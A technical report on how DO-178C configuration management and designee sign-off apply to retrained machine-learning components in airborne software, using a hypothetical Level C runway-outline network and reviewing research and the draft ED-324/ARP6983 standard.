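# Configuration management and designee sign-off for machine-learning components under DO-178C

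## Background: airborne software approval and trained models

Most developers of civil airborne software follow DO-178C to show an aviation authority that their software is acceptable. RTCA, a US standards body, issued it in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. Part of it covers configuration management, which means tracking the exact version of everything in a project and how each version came to differ from the last. In the United States, a private engineer with delegated authority, called a Designated Engineering Representative (DER), may sign off on the data behind a software change. Both practices were developed for code that people write and other people read. Developers now want to use neural networks in aircraft, and it is much less clear how well these practices work for software whose behaviour comes from training on data and changes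 with retraining.

### How a company gets software approved

A company seeking approval, called the applicant, applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The authority approves a type design, which consists of the drawings, specifications and other data that define a product. Every aircraft built to that design counts as the same approved product. Part 21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations governs US type certification, and transport airplanes must also meet the airworthiness standards in Part 25 (Sovero, *Aircraft Certification*, 2026). Software is approved as part of an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment and does not receive its own type certificate. The applicant must show that the whole system performs its function and that its failures stay within tolerable limits.

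The amount of evidence an applicant must provide depends on how severe a failure could be. In a system safety assessment, engineers identify the worst effect a fault in the function could have on the aircraft, and this determines the software level. The five levels correspond to five classes of failure in the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*: catastrophic (Level A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) and no safety effect (E). A major failure is one that, for example, significantly reduces safety margins or significantly increases the crew's workload. Level A software must meet the most demanding set of objectives, while Level E software has none.

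DO-178C sets objectives and leaves the applicant some freedom in how to reach them. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, traces the series back to a first edition in 1982. The 1992 edition, DO-178B, was a complete rewrite with a wider range of levels, while DO-178C, which took nearly seven years of committee work, was only an update. The study mainly reconstructs the reasoning behind the standard, and in that reconstruction the central argument is about correctness. Engineers refine the system requirements into software requirements, check that refinement, and show that the executable code satisfies the software requirements. At Level C they also write more detailed low-level requirements and check the source code against them. A separate safety assessment covers whether the system requirements are safe.

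Holloway and Graydon repeatedly found no stated reason why a particular set of objectives should be enough at a particular level. For ordinary software this is mostly an academic complaint, since long use substitutes for the missing reasons. With a trained model it becomes a practical problem, because if nobody wrote down why a requirement works, it is hard to tell whether it still works on a different kind of component.

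In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), better known as advisory circular AC 20-115D, the FAA accepts DO-178C as one means of showing compliance with the regulations. The standard is not law, and an applicant may propose another means, but an applicant who uses the circular must follow it in all applicable respects. The European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), works in much the same way. An alternative must provide an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it.

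AC 20-115D still appears to be current in December 2026. The FAA lists it as active. In a June status report the FAA (2026) names a successor, AC 20-115E, but only as a future document tied to a supplement on commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software that RTCA has yet to finish, and without a completion date. Nor is there a draft of it in the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment*, where the comment periods end in December. The existing circular does cover supplements to DO-178C for three techniques: model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods. None of them concerns machine learning. (The "models" of model-based development are design models from which engineers develop code. They have nothing to do with training.)

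The applicant sends the authority a small set of documents. The most important is the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification (PSAC), which explains how the applicant will show compliance. The applicant keeps the rest of the life-cycle data, such as test results and problem reports, and must produce any of it on request. Some life-cycle data is also part of the type design. According to the FAA circular, the type design includes source code and the design description at Level C but not at Level D, so editing Level C source code changes the approved design.

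### Controlling changes and signing for them

Configuration management keeps evidence tied to the item it describes. A test report is of little use if nobody knows which build the testers ran. Holloway and Graydon explain each part of configuration management by what could happen without it. Without problem reporting, a team can lose track of a known fault. Without change control, a team that found a defect would have to repeat every stage of development. Without control of the tools, a different version of the compiler might produce slightly different code from the same source. Their reconstruction places configuration management in a side argument about confidence, because it gives people grounds to rely on the evidence that the software is correct but adds none of that evidence itself. DO-178C applies its configuration management objectives at every level from D up to A.

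A DER is a private individual whom the FAA appoints to find that engineering data complies with the airworthiness standards. According to the FAA's *Designated Engineering Representatives (DER)*, candidates need an engineering degree or its equivalent, along with technical knowledge and experience, and each DER has a managing specialist at the agency who works in the same discipline. A company DER acts only for their employer, while a consultant DER works independently. Either kind may approve technical data or recommend that the FAA approve it. Section 183.29 of Title 14, eCFR's *Designated engineering representatives*, grants this authority within prescribed limits and under the FAA's general supervision. The person who signs for a change may well be on the applicant's payroll. The system is meant to work this way, so it matters a good deal exactly what that person signed for.

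In this report, a "change receipt" is any signed record that someone examined a named change. Neither DO-178C nor the FAA's handbook for DERs uses the term. It covers records as different as a developer's entry in a change log and an FAA form signed by a DER. The value of a receipt depends on who signed it, what they examined, and which rules they judged it against.

### What training produces

Engineers choose the steps in a hand-written program. In a neural network, they choose a fixed sequence of arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and training sets the long list of numbers, called weights, that the arithmetic uses.

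Suppose an applicant builds a function that takes images from a forward-facing camera and draws an outline around the runway on a cockpit display. The outline is advisory, and no aircraft system uses it to steer. The safety assessment classifies the function as Level C because a wrong outline could mislead the crew during an approach and add to their workload, though they would still have the windscreen and their other instruments. The applicant trained version 1.0 on 200,000 images in which people had marked the true outline of the runway.

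Write the network as $f(x; w)$, where $x$ is an image and $w$ is the list of weights. For each training image $x_i$ with its marked outline $y_i$, an error function $\ell$ returns a number that grows as the network's outline departs from the marked one. Training is a search for weights that make the average error small:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i; w),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $N$ is 200,000. The training program typically starts from random weights, calculates for every weight which direction would lower the error, moves them all a little way in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times:

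$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ gives the direction for each weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice, the program estimates the gradient from a small batch of images at a time. The developers stop training when the error on held-out images no longer improves, and they keep the weights from that point. Nobody writes down what a runway looks like at any stage of this process.

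To improve performance in winter, the applicant adds 10,000 images of snow-covered runways and retrains the model to produce version 1.1. $N$ is now 210,000, and the snow images supply about one term in twenty-one of the sum. Each training step adjusts the whole list of weights, not a separate set for snow, so nearly every number in the new file will differ from its predecessor, including numbers that help to find dry asphalt in sunshine. Most outlines will probably be much the same as before, but some will change, and an engineer cannot tell which ones by reading the weights.

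If the applicant had written the runway finder by hand, an engineer might have adjusted it for snow by lowering a contrast threshold. A comparison of the two versions would show one changed line. A reviewer could read it, find every place where the program uses the threshold, and decide which tests to run again. Code edits can have surprising effects elsewhere in the program, which is partly why careful review exists, but the changed line gives the reviewer something to reason from. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the network, the program that does the arithmetic may be identical, byte for byte, and a comparison of the weights shows only that they differ.

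Both versions are frozen models, meaning their weights stay fixed after release. The FAA calls this "learned" AI and distinguishes it from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. An applicant can still update a frozen model by recording data in flight, retraining on the ground and sending out a new version. Under the FAA's approach, each new version has to go through safety assurance, and the time this takes limits how often updates can come. The agency considers it impossible to qualify each version of a system that learns in service, so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. In its roadmap, the agency leaves that to research and suggests that it may need new regulations. Learning in service also complicates configuration management. A version number on a frozen model identifies one set of weights, but two aircraft with learning models could leave the factory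 with identical software and carry different software a month later. The runway function is the favourable case because its model is frozen.

A Level C function added to an aircraft already in service is also a fairly realistic case. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a final report from July 2026, examines an AI-assisted system for autonomous runway alignment at Level A, the highest level. The FAA roadmap is more cautious and suggests gaining experience first with functions whose failure would count as minor, one step below Level C. Adding the Level C function also involves the authority again, because an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate must be recertified before it can incorporate AI.

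### The open question

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021) reviewed whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with the way developers build machine-learning systems. In its roadmap, the FAA expects the regulations themselves to be adequate for frozen models, because they require a result (the system performs its intended function, and its failures are tolerable) without prescribing how the designer achieves it. However, the agency calls the existing software guidance inadequate for learned AI. DO-178C depends on unbroken traceability from system requirements down to code, and training breaks it because a network may have thousands of weights, none of which anyone can trace to a requirement. In June 2026, another final report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne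 Systems* (2026), still described uncertainty about how to certify such components with confidence.

A change receipt for version 1.1 would show that the applicant labelled the new weights, recorded the 10,000 added images and filed the test results, and that an engineer examined the package and signed it. Even if every entry is true, does a controlled, signed record of each change give assurance about a component whose behaviour comes from training?

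One can reasonably argue that trained models change little about software approval. Approval has always relied heavily on testing as well as reading the code, and a reviewer can judge a network's test results as well as any other software's. The counterargument is that DO-178C never relied on testing alone. Engineers test code against detailed requirements and can also read the source to see why it passes, which gives them some reason to expect the same behaviour on untested inputs. For the runway network, they have results only for the images they tested, so they need a separate argument that those images represent what the camera will meet in service. The disagreement is over whether an applicant can supply that argument and whether the person who signs has examined it.

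## Finding the configuration management objectives in DO-178C

The rules behind a change receipt are mostly in section 7 of DO-178C, with a summary in Table A-8. People who write about the subject often point to section 12.3 and Table A-10 instead, and anyone who follows those references will find no baseline requirements there. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for agency engineers who already knew the previous edition, lists every section and table of the standard. These are the relevant ones:

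| Subject | Text | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration management | Section 7 | A-8 |
| Certification liaison (dealings with the authority) | Section 9 | A-10 |
| Alternative methods of meeting an objective | Section 12.3 | None |

Section 12 has one subsection on configuration management, 12.1.5, which may have caused the confusion. It covers software that a company developed earlier and now wants to reuse.

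The tables are summaries, and the FAA guide notes that DO-178C now tells readers not to use them as checklists. Table A-8 shows why, because it has only six rows for the nine lettered configuration management objectives in Section 7.1, and one row combines four of them.

### The six rows of Table A-8

Suppose the applicant is moving the runway function from version 1.0 to version 1.1. Row 1 is identification. The team gives every configuration item its own name and version and lists both in its configuration management records. A configuration item is anything the team controls as a unit, from a requirements document to the file of weights. Holloway and Graydon explain that without these labels, nobody could be sure which item a piece of evidence refers to, which would put the evidence in doubt. *SCMP Sample* (2023), a consultancy's checklist for configuration management plans, adds that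 each item should be identifiable without the tool that stores it. Aircraft can stay in service for decades, probably longer than the applicant will keep its current repository software. Nobody can recognize a weights file by reading its contents, so it needs an identifier inside the file.

Row 2 covers baselines and traceability. A baseline is an approved set of items that the team freezes together and measures later changes against. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, describes the usual rules in its handbook *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*. Engineers can work on an item informally until it enters a baseline. After that, they can change it only by creating a new revision through change control and putting that revision in a later baseline. The items in a baseline must also be consistent with each other. The main record is the Software Configuration Index,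 which lists the exact items and versions that make up the product. The team also needs baselines to trace an item back to the material it came from. Without them, the applicant might hold the version 1.1 weights and a folder of 210,000 images and still be unable to show that the weights came from those images.

Row 3 combines four activities: problem reporting, change control, change review and status accounting. In the runway example, someone notices that version 1.0 draws poor outlines on snow and opens a problem report naming the item and version. In many companies, a change control board of engineers and managers then decides whether to fix the problem, defer it or reject the request. Change control keeps people from altering the item by any other route. In change review, engineers work out what the proposed change will affect. Status accounting is the running list of reported problems,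 approved changes and the status of each change. These activities produce problem reports and a change history. The other three depend on status accounting, because without it the board could not tell which problems were still open in which version.

DO-178C changed row 3 in two ways that matter for a trained model. First, change review must now include the effect on system requirements. According to the FAA guide, the software team has to report these effects to the system engineers and assess any response. For example, the system engineers need to know if training on snow means that crews will start using the outline in weather that the original safety assessment did not cover.

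The other alteration narrows change control. Teams must now record, approve and track only the changes that go into a new baseline derived from an earlier one. The guide concludes that temporary or exploratory baselines fall outside DO-178C altogether. That is sensible for programmers trying out ideas, but a machine-learning team might train forty candidate models and keep the one with the best test score. On this reading, the team need not keep any record of the other thirty-nine. If the team compared all forty on the same test images, though, the winner's score is probably due partly to luck, and a reviewer would want to know how many models the team tried.

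Row 4 covers archive, retrieval and release. The team stores the released items so that someone can later copy, rebuild, retest or modify the product, and it keeps archive and release records. If a pilot reports a bad outline in 2031 from an aircraft that still carries version 1.0, the company can investigate only if it has not overwritten the old weights with version 1.1.

Under row 5, load control, the company makes sure that only authorized software versions go into service and records which aircraft has which version. Without these records, it could discover a fault in version 1.1 and not know which operators to warn. DO-178C extended several of these duties to parameter data item files. A file of weights looks a lot like a parameter data item, which is data that influences how the software behaves without changing the executable code and that the team may manage as a separate item.

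Row 6 covers control of the life-cycle environment, meaning the compilers and other tools that produced the software. The team lists these tools in a separate Software Life Cycle Environment Configuration Index. For a model, the list would have to include the training software. If the list is missing or wrong, engineers may not be able to recreate a given version exactly.

Most of this works on any file, regardless of its contents. Change review is the exception, because it depends on an engineer being able to predict what a change will affect. Someone reviewing new model weights can follow the same steps and sign the same record, but has no changed line of code from which to predict the effects.

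### Control categories

All six objectives in Table A-8 apply at every level from D to A, which is unusual in DO-178C. Rapita Systems counts 71 objectives in the whole standard, 43 of them related to verification. Only 26 objectives apply at Level D, including the six in Table A-8.

DO-178C does not explain why it keeps all the configuration management objectives for less critical software. The most likely reason is that evidence is unusable without configuration management. A team can reasonably test less critical software less, but even a short test report has to refer to a known build.

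How strictly the team must control each item does vary. Holloway and Graydon explain that the annex tables assign each item of life-cycle data to a control category at each software level, and that section 7.3 lists the controls for each category. Control category 1 (CC1) requires all the controls, including baselines, problem reports, change review and formal release. The team must still identify an item in control category 2 (CC2), keep it traceable, protect it from unauthorized changes and retain it, but can skip the more formal steps.

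The requirements and the executable code are CC1 at every level where they apply. Test results are CC2 even at Level A. That makes sense, since engineers should not revise a test result but run the test again and file a new result if something was wrong with it.

Test cases and procedures are CC1 at Levels A and B but CC2 at Levels C and D. The runway function is Level C. If the applicant classifies its test images as test cases and procedures, the team could replace some of them without a formal change review, as long as it labels the new set and keeps the old one. For hand-written code this is a fairly small relaxation, because the source code is under stricter control and a reviewer can read it. The case for the network rests mostly on the test images, so it is odd to relax control over them. The applicant can still use CC1, and probably should.

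The assignments are also not entirely consistent. Holloway and Graydon noticed that at Level C, trace data, which links requirements to code and tests, has a lighter category in one table than in another. They assumed the stricter one.

### What Table A-10 adds

Table A-10 has three objectives, which are the same for Levels A through D. The applicant must establish communication and understanding with the authority. It must propose a means of compliance and get agreement on its certification plan, the PSAC. It must also provide substantiation, meaning evidence that it did what it planned.

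The authority usually reviews a project four times. Rapita Systems lists the reviews as planning, development, verification and certification, and says authorities generally want a project to pass each one before it moves on. The planning review is typically a desk exercise in which the authority reads the plans and checks that following them would satisfy DO-178C. The handbook calls the PSAC "essentially a compliance contract". A company that changes its verification methods after the planning review has to renegotiate that contract, which can take time and money.

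Table A-10 involves the authority in change control, which is otherwise an internal matter, but does not specify how to control a change. Without it, a change control board made up entirely of the applicant's employees could approve the retraining of the runway model and document it correctly under a procedure that nobody at the authority had seen. Through Table A-10, the authority agrees to the procedure beforehand and sees evidence of the outcome afterwards. If the PSAC for version 1.0 describes one trained model and never mentions retraining, even flawless change records for version 1.1 will not make up for that. Deciding what a plan for a machine-learning component should contain is a separate and harder problem.

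Two documents contain most of the substantiation. The Software Configuration Index, from Table A-8, shows the authority exactly which versions make up the product. The FAA guide describes the Software Accomplishment Summary as more or less a completed version of the PSAC. The summary must also cover open problem reports, including any functional limitations, possible effects on safety and the applicant's justification for leaving each problem unresolved.

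This disclosure is useful, but it can only include problems that somebody has found. Suppose version 1.1 draws worse outlines than version 1.0 on some dry runways. If nobody compared the two versions on those runways, there will be no problem report, and the summary will not list the problem.

### Trying the alternative methods on a model

Section 12.3 covers alternative methods of meeting an objective: exhaustive input testing, verification of several dissimilar versions of a program, software reliability models, and product service history. Formal methods used to be in this group but now have their own supplement. The applicant must justify an alternative method to the authority case by case. According to the FAA guide, DO-178C now recognizes that an applicant can do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that links the evidence to the claims it supports.

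The usual verification objectives fit neural networks badly, so section 12.3 is a natural place to look for alternatives. Exhaustive testing and service history are the most interesting ones because neither requires understanding how the software works internally.

In exhaustive testing, the team runs the software on every possible input. This suits components simple and isolated enough for the team to define all the inputs and their correct outputs. If every output is right, it hardly matters whether a programmer wrote the function or a training run produced it.

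The trouble is the number of inputs. Take a single greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, far smaller than anything a runway camera would produce. It has 4,096 pixels, and with 8 bits per pixel each can take 256 values, so the number of possible images is

$$256^{4096} = 2^{32768} \approx 10^{9864}$$

A computer testing a billion images a second since the beginning of the universe would have tested fewer than $10^{27}$ by now.

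Nearly all of these images are meaningless static, but exhaustive testing would be impossible even if the team tested only images that a camera could capture on an approach. The applicant would have to define that set, and nobody can list every runway under every combination of light, weather and dirt on the lens. The team would have to test a sample and argue that it was representative, which may be a good argument.

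The method could work for a very small network. A network with three 8-bit inputs has only 16,777,216 possible input combinations, and a team could automatically rerun all of them after each retraining. The team would also need the correct output for each combination, which is feasible if a formula defines the function. At that size, though, the applicant could store the outputs in a table instead of using a network.

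Service history looks more promising at first. The applicant cites a continuous period in which the software ran in a known environment while someone recorded its failures. If version 1.0 has flown for years without trouble, that record should count as some evidence, but it is unclear whether any of it still applies after retraining.

DO-178C does not answer this directly, but its service history criteria point fairly clearly to one answer. *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016) lists these criteria in a comparison of several standards. The applicant must show that the software was under configuration management throughout the service history period. The applicant must also identify every change to the configuration and investigate whether it makes the earlier history less applicable. A discussion paper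 published alongside DO-178C specifies that these changes include any change to the executable code or to parameter data item files. An applicant therefore cannot avoid this investigation by classifying the weights as data.

Ferrell and Ferrell (2002) came to a similar view of ordinary software patches in *Software Service History Handbook*, written for the FAA under the previous edition of the standard. When some users install a patch and others do not, an applicant has to divide the total service history among the versions. Only versions with a clear similarity to the intended use can contribute. Ferrell and Ferrell also ask whether the count of service time should restart after a major change, and note that the standard does not specify this. Some reliability models do restart it, because the earlier service time came from different software, while others try to compensate for the change.

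For the runway function, it is sensible to split version 1.0's record between the program that does the arithmetic and the weights. The program may be identical in both versions, and hours flown on version 1.0 are evidence that it does not crash or run out of memory. An applicant who had changed one line of hand-written code could carry much of the history across with a change impact analysis showing that the change could not reach the functions that matter. Retraining changes nearly all the weights at once, so the applicant cannot make that argument for them. The applicant could instead replay images recorded during version 1.0's flights and check whether version 1.1 draws the same outlines. This would be well worth doing, but the evidence would come from the new comparison rather than the hours already flown, and it would not cover situations those flights never met.

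Retraining can also keep an applicant from accumulating enough service hours. DO-178C sets no minimum, as *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) notes, and requires only more history when the applicant claims more credit. For a sense of scale, Mutuel and colleagues quote an EASA figure of over 100,000 hours for off-the-shelf hardware components at Level C. Suppose fifty aircraft carry the runway function, each makes four approaches a day, and the function runs for five minutes on each approach. The fleet would log about 6,100 hours a year and need more than sixteen years to reach 100,000. If the applicant retrains every year, no version will accumulate more than about 6,100 hours.

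Software's history can become less relevant even if the software never changes. Ferrell and Ferrell give the example of Ariane 5, a European rocket that reused software from Ariane 4. One reused function kept running after lift-off because of a requirement from a launch sequence that Ariane 5 did not have. It triggered an error that led to the loss of the rocket. Controlled records of the Ariane 4 software would not have revealed the problem, because the change was in how the rocket flew. An airline may take a similar risk when it starts using a frozen runway model in a new part of the world.

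Service history is hard to use even without these complications. When Mutuel and colleagues turned the existing criteria into decision diagrams, most paths led to discarding the history. The researchers, who worked for the avionics manufacturer Thales, reported that the company's practice at the time limited service history claims to hardware items no more critical than Level D. For a regularly retrained model, service history is at best supporting evidence.

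### Why these objectives should be enough

If the alternatives offer so little, the case for a model has to depend on the ordinary objectives, and we need to know why those objectives are supposed to work. To find out, Holloway and Graydon rewrote DO-178C as an assurance case, using diagrams that show each conclusion, its premises and the reason the premises are enough. They kept to the standard's own words wherever they could, avoided guessing at reasons not given in the text, and withheld judgement until the reconstruction was complete.

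The top of the Level D diagram contains the argument that software is correct if its requirements are sound and the code satisfies them. Neither premise is about safety, so the step from correct software to safe software depends on the separate safety process, which should already have put everything needed for safety into the requirements. A team can follow DO-178C faithfully and still implement bad requirements.

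The top of the argument has a real reason behind it, but most of the lower steps do not. For instance, to establish that the software requirements are a satisfactory refinement at Level D, a team must show that they comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and trace back to the system requirements. Neither DO-178C nor its supporting material explains why these are sufficient. Holloway and Graydon could only write that showing them is sufficient, which repeats the claim. Similarly, each of the six rows in the configuration management diagram has an understandable purpose, but there is no stated reason why the six together are adequate.

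The people who drafted DO-178C tried to write a full rationale. According to Holloway and Graydon, they generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but agreed very little about why. They disagreed even more about which objectives belonged at which level. These disagreements may partly explain why applicants report that different assessors ask for different things.

The reconstruction also revealed a gap that directly affects change receipts. DO-178C's glossary defines configuration management to include verifying that configuration items are correct and complete, but none of the configuration management objectives requires anyone to show either. Suppose the people who marked the 10,000 snow images consistently drew the runway edge along a snowbank. The applicant could assign identifiers to those images, put them in a baseline, archive them and trace the new weights to them.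 The applicant would then meet all six objectives in Table A-8 even though the model had learned the wrong edge.

Holloway and Graydon find DO-178C's main arguments generally adequate in the abstract, but they think judging the supporting arguments requires data from an actual project. They suggest that this may be a good reason for the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product.

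Defenders of DO-178C can reasonably answer the complaint about missing reasons. Engineers can measure how often a mechanical or electronic part fails and calculate the risk to the system. Software fails because of design errors, and Rapita Systems explains that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for those. The aviation industry therefore controls the software development process and requires specific activities to find and remove errors. Ferrell and Ferrell explain the assumption behind this, which is that careful development tends to produce software that does its job and has fewer unwanted behaviours. An article in Communications of the ACM describes a practical benefit of the previous edition, DO-178B. Teams had to define their activities in writing and make them repeatable, so auditors could check whether they had followed their plans.

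It is also unfair to expect a precise reason for each objective, because nobody knows how to measure what each one contributes. According to Ferrell and Ferrell, two expert groups drew up tables showing which DO-178B objectives service history could replace, but the wider community never accepted them because it is difficult to quantify what the processes do. A set of measures can work well together even if nobody can say how much each one contributes.

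This reply largely holds for conventional software, but it rests on experience with code that people write and read. That hardly matters for configuration management, because a file of weights can be stored and labelled much like a file of code, and an applicant has good reason to apply Table A-8 to a model in full. But the rest of the process was valuable largely because engineers found mistakes by reading requirements, designs and source code, and nobody can read a trained model the same way. A team can document a training run, repeat it exactly and pass every audit, and still produce a model with the same blind spot each time.

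## Agreeing a means of compliance for a machine-learning component

For conventional software, the applicant can name DO-178C in the PSAC as the means of compliance and go straight to the project details. Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have accepted a general method for trained models yet, so the applicant for the runway function has to propose one and get the authority to agree to it under Table A-10.

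The applicant should agree the means of compliance with the authority before training any model. If a reviewer finds that a hand-written program lacks a requirement or a test, the team can usually write it late, with some extra work. Missing evidence about a model is harder to supply afterwards. For example, if the developers use their test images to choose between candidate models, and the authority then asks for a score on images that played no part in development, the team must collect new images. A team that never recorded where its 200,000 training images came from may be unable to find out.

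In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) similarly recommends early, non-binding technical talks about new uses of AI, to avoid late surprises. Before discussing a detailed approval route, authorities would ask about the intended function, operating limits, data sources, validation evidence and monitoring after release.

### Where a trained model does not fit DO-178C

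*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2021) compares DO-178C's objectives with the way developers build a neural network with frozen weights. It reports problems with development and verification, but little trouble with planning, quality assurance or configuration management, apart from the size of the data sets.

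One problem is the loss of traceability that the FAA describes in its roadmap. Engineers normally trace requirements to code to find requirements that nobody implemented, and code to requirements to find code that nobody asked for. In the network, they can trace the code that does the arithmetic to a requirement for it, but they cannot trace a requirement about snow to particular weights.

The design is also unreadable. From Level C upwards, reviewers check the low-level requirements for accuracy and consistency, which assumes that a person can understand them. Testing can replace some of this review. DO-331, the supplement on model-based development, already allows running a design model on test cases for a similar purpose, and Dmitriev and colleagues would extend this to networks. The team would then have to verify that the test data is correct and complete, because it would replace some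 of the human review.

Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have executed, fails less obviously. At Level C the tests must execute every statement, and Levels B and A add stricter requirements for testing the program's decisions. Code that no test reaches may indicate a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that should not be there. If the hand-written runway finder had a branch for snow and the team had tested only dry runways, the coverage report would show that branch as unexecuted.

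The network puts every image through the same multiplications and additions, with no separate branch for snow, so processing a single photograph of dry asphalt could execute every statement. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input did so. The applicant can therefore fully meet the coverage objective without learning anything about whether the tests were adequate. Researchers have proposed measures that count the internal units of a network that the tests activate, but it is not clear how much activation would be enough at a given software level.

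### Adapting DO-178C

Dmitriev and colleagues proposed a way around these problems at Level D. They treat training as part of system development, which happens before the software process begins. The software team receives the trained network as a finished design and writes code from it, treating it as low-level requirements. The high-level requirements remain ordinary text that people can review and test against. At Level D, DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements and does not require structural coverage, so the difficult objectives no longer apply.

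This is a legitimate reading of the standard, but it works mainly because DO-178C requires so little evidence about the inside of a Level D component. An unreadable hand-written program would comply on much the same terms.

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tried the workflow on three versions of a hypothetical system that reads airport signs while an aircraft taxis. One reads signs aloud to the pilot and could be Level D. Another can brake the aircraft automatically if the pilot ignores a warning, which makes it Level C. The last guides an autonomous aircraft and would be Level B or A. They built the network for the Level D version, using 500 images from a flight simulator and about 50 real ones, mostly frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network had to detect signs with an average precision above 95%, and it exceeded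 99% on the combined test images. They concluded that the workflow could meet all the Level D objectives.

The score is weaker evidence than it looks because the team used failures on the test images to improve the network. At first the network did worse on those images than on the ones used for tuning. The team found that some conditions had too few training images and that some of the marked outlines were imprecise, so it corrected the data and retrained the network until it passed. This is good engineering, but it means the test result is no longer a fully independent check.

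There were also very few real images. If a model makes no errors on $n$ independent images, the largest error rate $p$ that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

For 50 images, $p$ is about 5.8%. If each image counts as one trial, even a perfect score on the real images would not quite have established the 95% requirement, which would take 59 images. The researchers wanted only to demonstrate the concept, and they ran the network on a PC without the camera or the aircraft hardware.

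At Level C the low-level requirements matter, so the gaps return. *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (2022), by the same three researchers, proposes addressing them through the system's architecture. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues then built such a system, described in *Runway Sign Classifier*. Two different networks process each image, and a conventional program compares their outputs. Each network had its own developer, programming language and design, and used images from a different flight simulator. The researchers reason that each network therefore needs only Level D assurance, although the system as a whole is Level C.

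The comparing program checks that both networks report the same type of sign and that their boxes around it overlap enough. It measures the overlap as the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

A value of 1 means identical boxes, and 0 means no overlap. If the value is below 0.32, the program marks the output as invalid.

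The researchers chose a threshold of 0.32 so that the system would give an answer more than 95% of the time, without working out how large an error would be dangerous. At that threshold, two boxes of equal size can be offset sideways by just over half their width and still pass. That may be good enough for noticing a sign, but it would be a large error in a runway outline. The paper also gives the overlap values behind the threshold a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54, but values between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.47. The discrepancy may just be a misprint.

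Of the 23 objectives the researchers analysed at Level C, they counted 14 as directly achieved and covered another four by testing the network rather than the final code. The system did not achieve the remaining five, which included tracing the low-level requirements, covering them with tests, and statement coverage. The researchers argued that the architecture made up for these five through its second network and the comparison.

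Whether they do depends on how often both networks make the same mistake. Suppose each is wrong on 1% of images. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong on one image in 10,000. If half the images that one network gets wrong are also misread by the other, both will be wrong on one in 200. Using different programming languages does little to prevent shared errors when the difficulty is in the image, such as glare or a sign half buried in snow. Both networks also learned from simulated images, and two simulators could easily leave out the same features of the real world.

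These studies are best read as history. The researchers wanted a way to use existing standards while a new one was being prepared, and Schumann said in a 2022 talk that there was no recognized means of compliance for machine learning even at low criticality. The system was hypothetical, so no authority had to decide whether the argument was good enough. An applicant could still propose the same approach, but would have to persuade the authority on the five objectives.

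### Learning assurance under the draft standard

Learning assurance means controlling and checking the data and the training process as well as the finished program. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing a standard for it, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. The unit of assurance is the ML constituent, which is one or more models together with their data processing.

Developers usually draw the conventional software process as a V, with requirements going down one side and the matching tests coming up the other. The sign-reading study followed a W-shaped process, which EASA's early work on neural networks introduced. The W adds steps for collecting and checking data, training the model and verifying the trained model. The team turns the model into code for the aircraft only after these steps, and then verifies it again. For the runway function, the team would set requirements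 for the images, such as how many snow-covered runways to include and at what times of day. It would check the images against those requirements and test the trained network before porting it to the aircraft's computer.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, sets out the scope of the standard's first issue. That issue covers only models that are trained by supervised learning, where people supply the right answers, and that do not adapt in service. The function can be no more critical than Level C. Information security and human factors are outside the first issue, and other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, are left to the second. The runway function falls just within these limits. If the applicant later connected the outline to an autopilot and the safety assessment moved the function to Level B, the first issue would no longer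 cover it.

The draft also treats errors differently from conventional software standards. In ordinary software, a wrong output is a defect that the team must fix or justify leaving in place. Every useful image model gets some images wrong, so under the draft a model's safety depends on its performance against set thresholds and on which errors are acceptable. This is probably the only realistic way to treat a neural network, but it makes the assessment depend heavily on how the applicant chose the test images.

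The presentation's most important point for retraining is that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, with allowance for open problem reports. On this view, a retrained version 1.1 must be qualified on its own evidence, however closely it resembles version 1.0.

The standard is late. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from August to mid-September 2025. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027, so even if the committee meets its target, the first applicants will have to interpret the text without them. Publication will not make the standard an accepted means of compliance,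 because each authority has to decide for itself whether to accept it.

Until then, an applicant can propose objectives from the draft in the PSAC for one project. The applicant should copy the text of those objectives into the plan, because the draft may change before the project ends.

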